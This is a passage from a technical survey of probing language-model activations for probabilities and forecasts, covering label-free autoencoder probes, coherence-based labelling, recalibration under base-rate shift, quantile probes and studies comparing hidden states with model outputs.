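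They then trained an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder compresses an embedding into ten numbers, z₁ to z₁₀, and the decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from them. Training alternates between two tasks:

1. Given an event's embedding, the autoencoder has to reproduce it.
2. Given the same embedding, the autoencoder has to produce the embedding of the complement, after the sign of z₁ has flipped and the other nine numbers have stayed the same.

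The number z₁ therefore has to encode whatever separates an event from its complement, while the other numbers encode what the two share, such as the number of rolls. Log-odds also separate an event from its complement, by a change of sign. A probability of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85, and its complement, 0.3, has log-odds of −0.85. So Zhu and colleagues treat z₁ as log-odds and convert it to a probability with the same function that a linear probe uses.

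The method also needs no confidence term to avoid the trivial answer of 0.5. If z₁ were always 0, flipping its sign would change nothing, and the decoder would have to build two different embeddings from the same ten numbers. Training penalises values of z₁ far from zero, so any distortion is towards 0.5 rather than certainty.

But the sign flip doesn't determine the scale. Doubled log-odds would still change sign for the complement, and would turn probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 into 0.84 and 0.16, which also add up to 1. The team chose the scale by using a temperature of 5 in the conversion.

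Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 480 questions about combinations of dice that were not in the training set. They measured incoherence as the average distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for an event and its complement. The table also gives the correlation with the true probability and the mean squared error against it.

| Method | Incoherence | Correlation | Squared error |
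|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, rescaled so that each pair adds up to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder without the sign flip | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on the true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The autoencoder's probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. The two sets had a correlation of 0.90, so they seem to contain largely the same information. Simple arithmetic achieved similar coherence. If a model gives 0.8 for an event and 0.4 for its complement, dividing both by their sum, 1.2, gives 0.67 and 0.33. The difference in incoherence between this method and the autoencoder was not statistically significant.

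Better prompting helped Gemma more than the autoencoder did. When the team put both events in one prompt and let Gemma reason before answering, incoherence fell to nearly zero, the correlation rose to 0.81 and the squared error fell to 0.07. For Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder reduced incoherence on the training questions from 0.24 to 0.07, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate than those the model stated.

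Overfitting probably explains the linear probe's failure, so the failure is weak evidence against using labels. Gemma's embeddings have 3,584 entries, and there were 3,456 training examples, so a linear model could fit them almost perfectly whatever the labels were. The probe's correlation on the training set was indeed 1.0. Penalising large weights is a common remedy, and a probe trained that way would be a fairer comparison.

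This method has the same sign problem as CCS, as results from other layers show. The recovered probabilities had a correlation of −0.76 with the truth at layer 25 and −0.79 at layer 19. The variable was probably reversed, since the training doesn't determine which sign means "likely". Comparing the recovered probabilities with the stated ones would have revealed this without any true answers, because their correlation was also strongly negative (−0.87 at both layers).

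The activations at layer 37 might contain information that the stated probabilities lack. On the training questions, the probabilities recovered from that layer had a correlation of 0.89 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.83 for the last layer and 0.80 for the stated probabilities. But choosing layer 37 for this reason requires knowing the true probabilities, which nobody does for an election.

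Dice questions also lack most of what makes forecasting hard. Each question contains everything needed to answer it, so the model doesn't have to weigh conflicting reports or guess at missing information. The questions all follow a few templates, which consistently form the complement by swapping "greater than" and "less than or equal to". News questions vary much more in wording, and the complement of "Party X will win" covers every other party as well as a cancelled election, so a sign flip that works on dice questions might not work on news questions.

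### Labels that predict one another

Label-free methods can also work on a model's outputs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduce internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of true/false labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels by

U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

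The method finds each log-probability by showing the model the other examples with their labels and asking for the missing label. One example of a contradiction is two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled true. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts from a few random labels (eight often works well), then adds or changes one at a time. It keeps every change that raises U and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

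Wen and colleagues found that training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for maths solutions and common misconceptions. The method reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. It failed when the team defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because the model could not infer that preference. This limit may not matter for forecasting, because the likelihood of an event is a much more familiar concept.

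The larger difficulty is that the method produces labels, not probabilities. If a model assigns a credence of 0.7 to each of ten independent events, the method would label all ten true, because "true" scores higher than "false" for each one (ln 0.7 is −0.36 and ln 0.3 is −1.20). Yet the chance that all ten happen is only about 3%. If the events are related, each label also becomes evidence for the next. Labelling "Party X will win in the north" as true makes a win in the south look more likely, so the labels could end up describing a landslide to which the model never assigned a high probability.

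A researcher could instead read the probability of one label given the others. This would treat guesses as evidence unless the other labels were settled facts, in which case the method would again depend on known answers.

No study seems to have fitted a label-free probe to real forecasting questions and scored its probabilities against the outcomes. In the closest test on real events, Elbadry and colleagues tried a label-free probe on facts that changed after the training cutoff, and it did little better than chance. The autoencoder would be easy to try on forecasts, since any yes/no question can be reworded to ask about the opposite outcome. But it would be useful only if its probabilities were more accurate than those a model states when it sees both versions in one prompt.

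## Turning a probe's score into a probability

Most of the probes described so far compute a score z from the activations and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the function from the linear-probe formula. The function would do the same for a probe with random weights, so a number in that range isn't necessarily a meaningful probability. A reading of 0.7 is a good forecast only if about 70% of the questions with that reading resolve "yes", which can be established by comparing readings with outcomes. That comparison can't establish whether the model itself is 70% confident, as it must be for the reading to be its credence.

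Cross-entropy training pushes a probe's readings towards outcome frequencies, but only for questions like those it was trained on, and even then the readings can be off if the sample is limited. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. A linear probe with thousands of weights can easily reach that point. Scaling up its weights then lowers the training loss without making it more accurate on new questions. Penalising large weights or stopping training early reduces this problem, but neither helps when the new questions come from a different population.

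### When the base rate changes

Suppose half of a probe's training questions resolved "yes", and the probe gives a new question a score of 0.7. The new question comes from a set in which only 30% will resolve "yes". The activations within each class have the same distribution as in training, so only the mix of "yes" and "no" questions has changed.

Out of 100 training questions with this reading, about 70 resolved "yes" and 30 "no". In the new set, "yes" questions are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as common as before and "no" questions are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as common. The 70 and 30 become 42 and 42, so the corrected probability is 0.5. The general formula follows from Bayes' rule:

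new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). π_old is the share of "yes" in the training set, and π_new is the share in the new set. Here the old odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Multiplying them by 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 gives new odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5.

Even a perfectly calibrated probe needs this correction for the base rate, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out for classifiers in general. The correction can be large. Of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions that *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* uses for testing, 83% resolved "no". With only 17% resolving "yes", a score of 0.7 from a probe trained on balanced data falls to 0.32. For a correctness probe, the base rate is the share of the model's answers that are right, so it changes whenever the questions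 get harder or easier.

The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every score (−0.85 in the example), so it doesn't change the ranking. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that any error in the log-odds also stays the same size, although the error in the probability may grow or shrink. If the probe had given 0.8 where 0.7 was right, the corrected figure would be 0.63 instead of 0.50, so the error would grow from 0.10 to 0.13.

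### When the correction fails

Label shift is the assumption that each class looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) associates it with cases where the label causes the features, such as a disease causing symptoms. During an outbreak, more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms.

Forecasting doesn't have this structure, because the level of the Rhine in August cannot affect activations that a model computed in July. The base rate may have changed because the evidence changed, and the activations may already reflect that. Suppose half of the training questions had strong evidence and resolved "yes" 70% of the time, and the other half had weak evidence and resolved "yes" 30% of the time. If all the new questions have weak evidence, their base rate is 30% and the probe correctly gives each of them 0.3. Applying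 the formula would count the change twice and lower each probability to 0.16.

The correction is safest when the researcher caused the difference in base rates, for example by randomly discarding "no" questions to balance the training set. Random discarding doesn't change what the remaining "no" questions look like, so the formula gives the right probabilities for new questions from the original pool. The correction is much harder to justify when a truth probe trained on statements about cities is applied to statements about elections, because the subject changes as well as the base rate.

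The link between evidence and outcomes can also change, for example if polls become less accurate. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes several kinds of shift, and the base-rate formula applies only to the kind in which the distribution of features within each class stays the same.

### Recalibrating with outcomes

If some of the new questions have resolved, a researcher can use them to fit a correction to the probe's readings without knowing why the readings are wrong. Guo and colleagues describe three common methods, all of which leave the probe unchanged.

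Temperature scaling divides every score z by a constant T. A T above 1 moves all readings towards 0.5, which corrects general overconfidence. It can't correct for a changed base rate because a reading of 0.5 stays at 0.5. T is separate from the sampling temperature.

Platt scaling replaces z with az + b. The slope a multiplies the score, as 1/T does, and b shifts all the scores up or down, so the base-rate correction is the special case with a = 1. If the fitted a is negative, higher scores went with fewer "yes" outcomes, which for a label-free probe would indicate that its sign is reversed.

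| Raw reading | Base-rate correction from 50% to 30% | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Isotonic regression produces steps that never decrease by merging neighboring groups of questions whose "yes" frequencies are out of order. Suppose three equal-sized groups have readings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and resolve "yes" 50%, 40% and 60% of the time. The first two frequencies are out of order, so the method merges those groups and gives both 0.45, while the third gets 0.60. Isotonic regression can correct distortions that Platt scaling can't, such as readings that are accurate below 0.5 and too high above it, but it can also fit noise in a small sample more easily.

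Guo and colleagues found that simple corrections usually worked best. For one image classifier with 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression to 5.0%. A version of Platt scaling with thousands of parameters raised it to 25.5%. The choice of correction may matter little for yes/no forecasts when many outcomes are known. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) recalibrated forecasts from outside the language model on 4,974 questions and got a Brier score of 0.0757 with Platt scaling and 0.0756 with isotonic regression.

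None of these methods can improve a probe's ranking of questions if its higher scores already tend to go with more likely outcomes. They also apply the same correction to all questions with the same score. If a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.9 for elections and 0.5 for sports, a single correction may leave it at 0.7 and miss both errors. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) found cases where language models had similar confidence on different inputs but that confidence needed different corrections.

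A partial remedy is to fit a correction for each type of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate offset for each of nine question sources and penalises large offsets. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* combines a correction for each group with one for all questions. It weights the group's own correction by n/(n + 50), where n is the group's number of resolved questions, so a group with 50 resolved questions gets half its correction from its own data.

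### Borrowed outcomes

When all the questions are still open, the obvious alternative is to use similar questions that resolved recently. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* shows how this can fail. The team fitted corrections for the probabilities Qwen3-32B stated on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then tested the corrections on later questions from the same platforms and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

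| Correction | ECE, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |

Both corrections helped on the original platforms but hurt on Kalshi. A different base rate is a likely cause. After Platt scaling, the forecasts were on the right side of 0.5 for 82.7% of the original test questions, about what forecasting "no" every time would have achieved. On Kalshi the figure was 59.6%, which suggests "yes" was much more common there.

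Recent outcomes can also mislead when the questions come from the same source. Suppose 30 of 100 questions about whether something will happen by December will resolve "yes". By June, perhaps 15 of those events have happened and their questions have resolved, but none of the "no" questions can resolve until December. A researcher who used every question resolved by June would calculate a base rate of 100% instead of 30%. Using only questions whose original deadline has passed avoids this, but excludes questions with distant deadlines.

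*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* held out one forecast at a time to test its correction, but other forecasts of the same question could remain in the training data. The paper warns that its results may therefore overstate how well the correction works on new questions.

Recalibration can't fix a probe that no longer ranks the new questions well. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for uncertainty worked well on the kind of data they were trained on but largely failed on unfamiliar data, where only one beat a simple untrained baseline.

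### Market prices and assumed base rates

Market prices are available before a question resolves, and a price of 0.7 is more informative than a single outcome of 0 or 1. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* trained a small language model to adjust the probabilities stated by larger models. When the small model adjusted Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities, the Brier score was 0.125 after training only on crowd forecasts and market prices, compared with 0.127 after training only on outcomes.

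But the adjusted forecasts inherit the crowd's errors. When the team moved every human forecast in the training data halfway to 0.5, ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.174, even though the training also used outcomes. The ranking hardly changed. Prices can also reflect traders' favourite opinions, and most questions, such as the arsenic level in an untested district, have no market. Where a market exists, its price may be the better forecast. The human forecasts in this study had a Brier score of 0.061, although they may have drawn on news that arrived after the model made its forecast.

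A researcher who has neither outcomes nor prices can assume a base rate and use the odds formula, but the result depends heavily on the rate assumed. A reading of 0.7 from a balanced probe becomes 0.37 if the base rate is 20% and 0.61 if it is 40%. For a new kind of event, historical records may not show which base rate is closer to the true one.

Some methods estimate the new base rate from unlabelled questions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* uses a classifier's known error rates. Suppose a probe scores above 0.5 on 80% of "yes" questions and 20% of "no" questions. If it scores above 0.5 on 38% of the new questions, the new base rate is (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30. This method doesn't require a calibrated probe. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) first calibrates the classifier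 on labelled data, then estimates the base rate from its outputs on the new questions.

These methods also assume that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. In the example with strong and weak evidence, the probe scored 70% of "yes" questions and 30% of "no" questions above 0.5 in training. It scores none of the new questions above 0.5, so the estimated base rate is (0 − 0.30)/(0.70 − 0.30) = −0.75. This impossible value shows that the assumption has failed, but a less extreme change could produce a wrong estimate that looks reasonable.

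A researcher can also borrow a correction from earlier work. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) does this when it multiplies the log-odds of its averaged forecasts by √3, raising a forecast of 0.7 to 0.81. This can help if averaging has made the forecasts too cautious, but it would make an overconfident probe even more overconfident.

### Outcome frequency and the model's credence

Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of its predictions for a group of elections, and the candidates it favours win 70% of them. A probe that accurately measured the model's credence would read 0.9. Recalibrating the probe to outcomes would change the reading to 0.7, which is a better forecast but a worse measure of the model's credence. A credence of 0.9 would favour paying 0.8 for a bet that returns 1 if the model's candidate wins, but the recalibrated reading would wrongly suggest that the model should decline.

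A probe trained on outcomes has this problem even without recalibration, because cross-entropy training would already have pushed its readings for these elections towards 0.7. The two targets are the same only if the model's own credences match the outcome frequencies.

A probe trained on outcomes may pick up the model's judgement. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) cite earlier evidence of this in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* as a reason to separate two targets. They asked models whether programs were correct, then tried to predict whether each program passed its tests and whether the model's verdict was right. These targets differ when a model correctly rejects a faulty program, because the program fails but the verdict is right. They trained one probe only on programs for which the model's verdict was right, so "the program works" and "the model thinks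 it works" always had the same label. Such data cannot show which of the two a probe has learned, so a researcher has to look at cases where the model is wrong.

A researcher can measure something closer to the model's credence by using labels from the model's own output. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates confidence to how often a model's answers agree with each other, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. When the language of the questions changed, this method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But a model can repeat the same wrong answer, so high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

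### Probabilities for quantities

The answer to many open questions is a number, such as the lowest level of the Rhine in August. A forecast then needs a whole distribution, which a researcher can describe with quantiles. The 25% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 25% chance of being below. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) trains probes to recover the distribution of a model's own numerical forecasts.

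Llama-2-7B received series of numbers written as text and produced the next number 100 times. The probe read the activations at the last token in the model's last eight layers, before the model had written any digit. It predicted seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%. For each quantile, small neural networks predicted the order of magnitude and then the value at that scale, because an ordinary loss would have given too much weight to the largest numbers.

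For a quantile level τ, a predicted value q and a sampled number y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

With τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 when the prediction q is one unit too low and 0.1 when it is one unit too high. The average loss is lowest when 90% of the samples fall below q, which makes q the 90% quantile.

The team then measured coverage, the share of the model's samples that fell inside the predicted intervals. On synthetic series such as noisy waves, the 50% intervals contained 48.2% to 52.7% of the samples, and the 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1%. The team used the 90% intervals to assess how well the probes transferred to 31 real datasets, including air passengers and births in the United States.

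| Training series | Test series | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 90.5% to 91.3% |
| Real | Real, same datasets | 88.5% |
| Real | Real, other datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic | Real | 67.7% |

These figures measure agreement with the model's samples, not with the actual outcomes. The team also compared single-number forecasts with the true next values on synthetic series. The probe's estimate of the mean had a squared error of 0.0562, close to the 0.0555 from averaging the model's 100 samples. The probe took 0.034 seconds, while generating one sample took 1.59 seconds.

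Quantiles also give probabilities for yes/no questions. If the 5% quantile for the Rhine's lowest level is 60 centimetres and the 25% quantile is 85, a straight line between them gives a 21% chance that the river falls below 80. This is an estimate of the model's credence. To calibrate it as a forecast, a researcher would have to check how often real values fell below each predicted quantile, which again requires known outcomes.

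## Whether the activations hold more than the output does

With enough resolved questions, a researcher can recalibrate a model's stated probability or its output margin as easily as a probe's score. A probe is therefore worth using only if it separates likely events from unlikely ones better than the recalibrated outputs do. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from settled questions. On those, the activations usually hold some information that the outputs lack, but the amount shrinks as researchers compare them with better outputs.

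### Ranking the answers to one question

The largest gaps come from factual recall. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure what a model knows about a question by how well a score puts right answers above wrong ones. They take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K works like an AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. The team compared three scores from the output with one from the activations. The first output score is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second is the same probability adjusted for length. The third is the probability that the model responds "True" when shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is right. The activation score is the reading of a linear probe on the question and answer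 together.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
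| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones. But its highest score is only 0.465, so if the scores were read as probabilities, even the top-ranked answer would be more likely wrong than right.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the right one if it was missing. In all twelve combinations of model and subject, the probe had a higher average K than the best output score. It was 40% higher on average, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

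On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This is hard to exploit, because in practice a probe can only rank answers that somebody has proposed. The sampled answer with the highest probe score was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the answer the model was most likely to generate.

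When researchers compare answers to the same question, the question's difficulty can't affect the result, which is a big advantage over most correctness probing. They could do the same with forecasts by scoring each candidate for prime minister and computing K once the appointment is known.

However, the comparison favours the probe in two ways. The team trained the probe on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions but didn't fit the output scores to any data. Their definition of hidden knowledge also requires the activations to beat every possible output score, and they tested only three. The gap depends heavily on the output score used. For Llama, it is small only because the "True" score did well, and the other two scores were much further behind the probe.

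### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues found a case where the output looked far worse than it was. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a candidate conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made the other half invalid. The model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 when tested on logical structures absent from its training data.

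The output margin also contained this information. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, and the margin had an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. But the model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, and all 1,200 margins were. On average, they were 4.6 standard deviations too high. The information was therefore lost only when the model reduced the margin to a yes-or-no answer.

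To correct this, the team replaced zero with a fitted threshold τ and counted the answer as "yes" only if the margin was above τ. The best value of τ was about 2.93, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on logical structures that the team had not used to fit it. A margin of 2.93 corresponds to an output probability of 0.95, so on this task a researcher who took the output at face value would have read 0.95 where the evidence was roughly even.

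Setting τ at the median margin worked equally well, because half of the conclusions were known to be valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples moved the average margin to almost zero, largely preserved the ranking and raised accuracy to 81.4%.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
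| AUROC of output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's for a different reason: 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no". Reading the margin avoids this problem too.

At 8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. But the margin's AUROC was already 0.980, so the probe could improve on it by at most 0.020. The probe achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement at 0.6B and 40% at 8B, so its advantage shrank much less as a share of the possible improvement than in absolute terms. On forecasts, the probe on the Eternis forecaster and the stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, which left much more room for improvement.

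Correcting the threshold is also harder on open questions. The best threshold depends on the prompt's wording. When Villuri and colleagues reused τ on a wording whose average margin differed by two standard deviations, accuracy was only 63% to 75%. Using the median as the threshold requires knowing that half the answers are "yes", and nobody knows what share will be "yes" in a new set of open questions.

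A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in factual recall, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the answers, so K stays the same. A bias toward some answers could explain part of the gap. "BMW" is a familiar name that often appears near "B58", and a probe trained on labelled answers can learn to discount that kind of familiarity.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

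When a model's written answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a probe to find out why.

| Diagnosis | Output margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a new threshold, or worked examples |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | ranks well | access to the activations |
| Absent | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | neither |

They tested the scheme on a maze task in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model judges whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position was the true end point of another ant's path, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was right. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance. With two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

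The shorter mazes are the better comparison for forecasting, because the model had computed part of the answer and both readings were far from perfect. Results on them suggest that activations could add more than 0.008 to a forecast, but they come from one synthetic task and a very small model.

Another failure doesn't fit the scheme. When the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. No threshold can correct that, though Platt scaling with a negative slope would.

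Forecasts also complicate the third diagnosis. A conclusion either follows or doesn't, so two AUROCs near 0.5 show that the model hasn't worked it out. But when events are close to coin tosses, even the best possible forecaster would have an AUROC near 0.5, so two such scores on election questions could mean either that the model missed the evidence or that nobody could have predicted the results.

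### A result that a better baseline reversed

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) changed the conclusion of *Correctness Is a Direction* after changing the baseline. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored new answers by how far their activations lay along it. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this method chose the right answer to 80% of a set of school science questions, compared with 48% for the model's output. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gains across five models were 38 to 52 percentage points. They concluded in the abstract that activations contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its behaviour.

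The output score in that comparison was cloze scoring, which measures how probable an answer's words are after the question, adjusted for length. The model is given only one answer at a time, so a wrong answer in common words can score higher than a correct answer in unusual ones.

The paper's current title is *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. Armstrong and colleagues added baselines in which the model sees all the options labeled with letters, and its answer is taken from the output scores of the letters. The direction did worse than the best of these baselines in all 36 combinations they tested. It still beat cloze scoring in 34 of them, so the original gains mostly reflected how poor cloze scoring is.

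Even in the first version, using the direction to choose among five answers that a model had generated to each trivia question did not improve accuracy. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answers. A perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%.

The lettered baselines don't prove that the activations lack the information. The direction was applied to answers presented one at a time, and a model that sees all the options can do calculations that it can't do when it sees only one. A probe on the lettered prompt might beat the model's lettered answers. But to be worth choosing as a method, a probe has to beat the best way of asking the model.

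The same objection applies to the work of Gekhman and colleagues, whose output scores also assess one answer at a time. It also applies to the advantage Sarfati and colleagues found for the probe on GLM-4.5-Air, since they compared the probe only with stated confidence.

### Reading another model's activations

A probe that predicts whether a model will be right may be using something specific to that model or something any capable reader could extract from the question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these by comparing probes trained on the model's own activations with probes trained on another model's. One probe used Llama's activations to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, and another used Gemma's activations for the same question to predict whether Llama would. All the probes used activations from the question alone.

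On full test sets of factual and mathematical questions, the other model's activations usually worked as well as the model's own. Only Gemma's own activations gave a consistent advantage on factual questions, of about 0.02 in AUROC. Gemma's activations were also the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may simply be more informative about questions in general.

The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, and this agreement could hide knowledge specific to each model. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own activations than with those of the best other model. The other models include the much larger Qwen-3-32B.

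| Model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, models disagree | Competition maths, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.018 | 0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | 0.015 | −0.004 |

On trivia, a model's own activations now had an advantage in all three cases, but on maths they had none. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the explanation that the probe detects whether the model has retrieved a particular memory. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself, which every model is given.

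The size of the trivia advantage is uncertain because of how the team chose the questions. If Gemma's activations contain some sign of whether Gemma will succeed, the probe uses it to predict Llama's success, which works as long as the two models succeed and fail together. On questions where they disagree, this sign always gives the wrong prediction, so Gemma's activations look worse than they would without it. The maths results show that selecting such questions doesn't produce an advantage by itself, but it may enlarge a real one.

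No study has repeated the experiment on forecasts. If a prompt contains five news articles, every model has the same evidence, as with a maths problem, so another model's activations might work as well as the model's own. Forecasts that depend on what a model learned in training about a politician or a company should give results more like those for trivia questions.

### What activations add to a full baseline

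A probe can be weaker than the output and still be useful, provided it makes different mistakes. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested this by combining everything available without the activations, then adding the activations and measuring the gain. Their baseline had five parts:

1. which answer the model chose
2. its length and format
3. its text
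4. token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers
5. the prompt

Five classifiers, each trained on one part, made predictions that another classifier was trained to combine. A second version of the combining classifier also received a probe's prediction. In one task, the models had to name the catalogue identifier of a computer-security weakness or attack technique from its description, and an invented identifier counted as an error. In the other task, the models answered multiple-choice questions on security.

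| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probes scored highest on identifiers, but there they added almost nothing to a baseline classifier given only the identifier. That baseline already had an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen, partly because the same identifiers could appear in both training and test data. The multiple-choice results are a better guide to forecasting because the baseline there left room for improvement.

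The two multiple-choice rows for Llama show how a weak baseline inflates the gain from adding activations. Llama often explained its choice, but the first baseline left out the explanation. Including the explanation cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039 and hardly changed the combined result. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and agreement among answers, the activations added more, but the combined classifier did worse.

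In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) trained a classifier on the model's output in the same way as they trained a probe on its activations. They wrote physics problems with an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy, and tried to predict whether changing the detail would lower the model's confidence in the right answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.760, a classifier trained only on the spread of the model's next-token probabilities had 0.727, and a classifier trained on the prompt's words had 0.651. With 135 sets of problems, the difference between the probe and the output classifier was too small to establish that the probe was better.

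Other studies compare probes with classifiers that use the question instead of the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares each probe with the best of four such classifiers, based on the question's words, simple features such as its length, its subject, and its expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, using activations raised accuracy at predicting whether the model would answer correctly by 2.4 percentage points on all the questions and lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure ones, both within the noise. On Llama 3.2 3B, it raised accuracy by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions. A similar comparison on a larger Qwen model found nearly the same small gain as on Qwen3-1.7B, so model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Results from one model may therefore not apply to another.

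A model's mistakes can also be visible in the text it writes. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted whether the 4B model was right better than a probe did (AUROC 0.947 versus 0.818). The model's failures were often obvious fragments.

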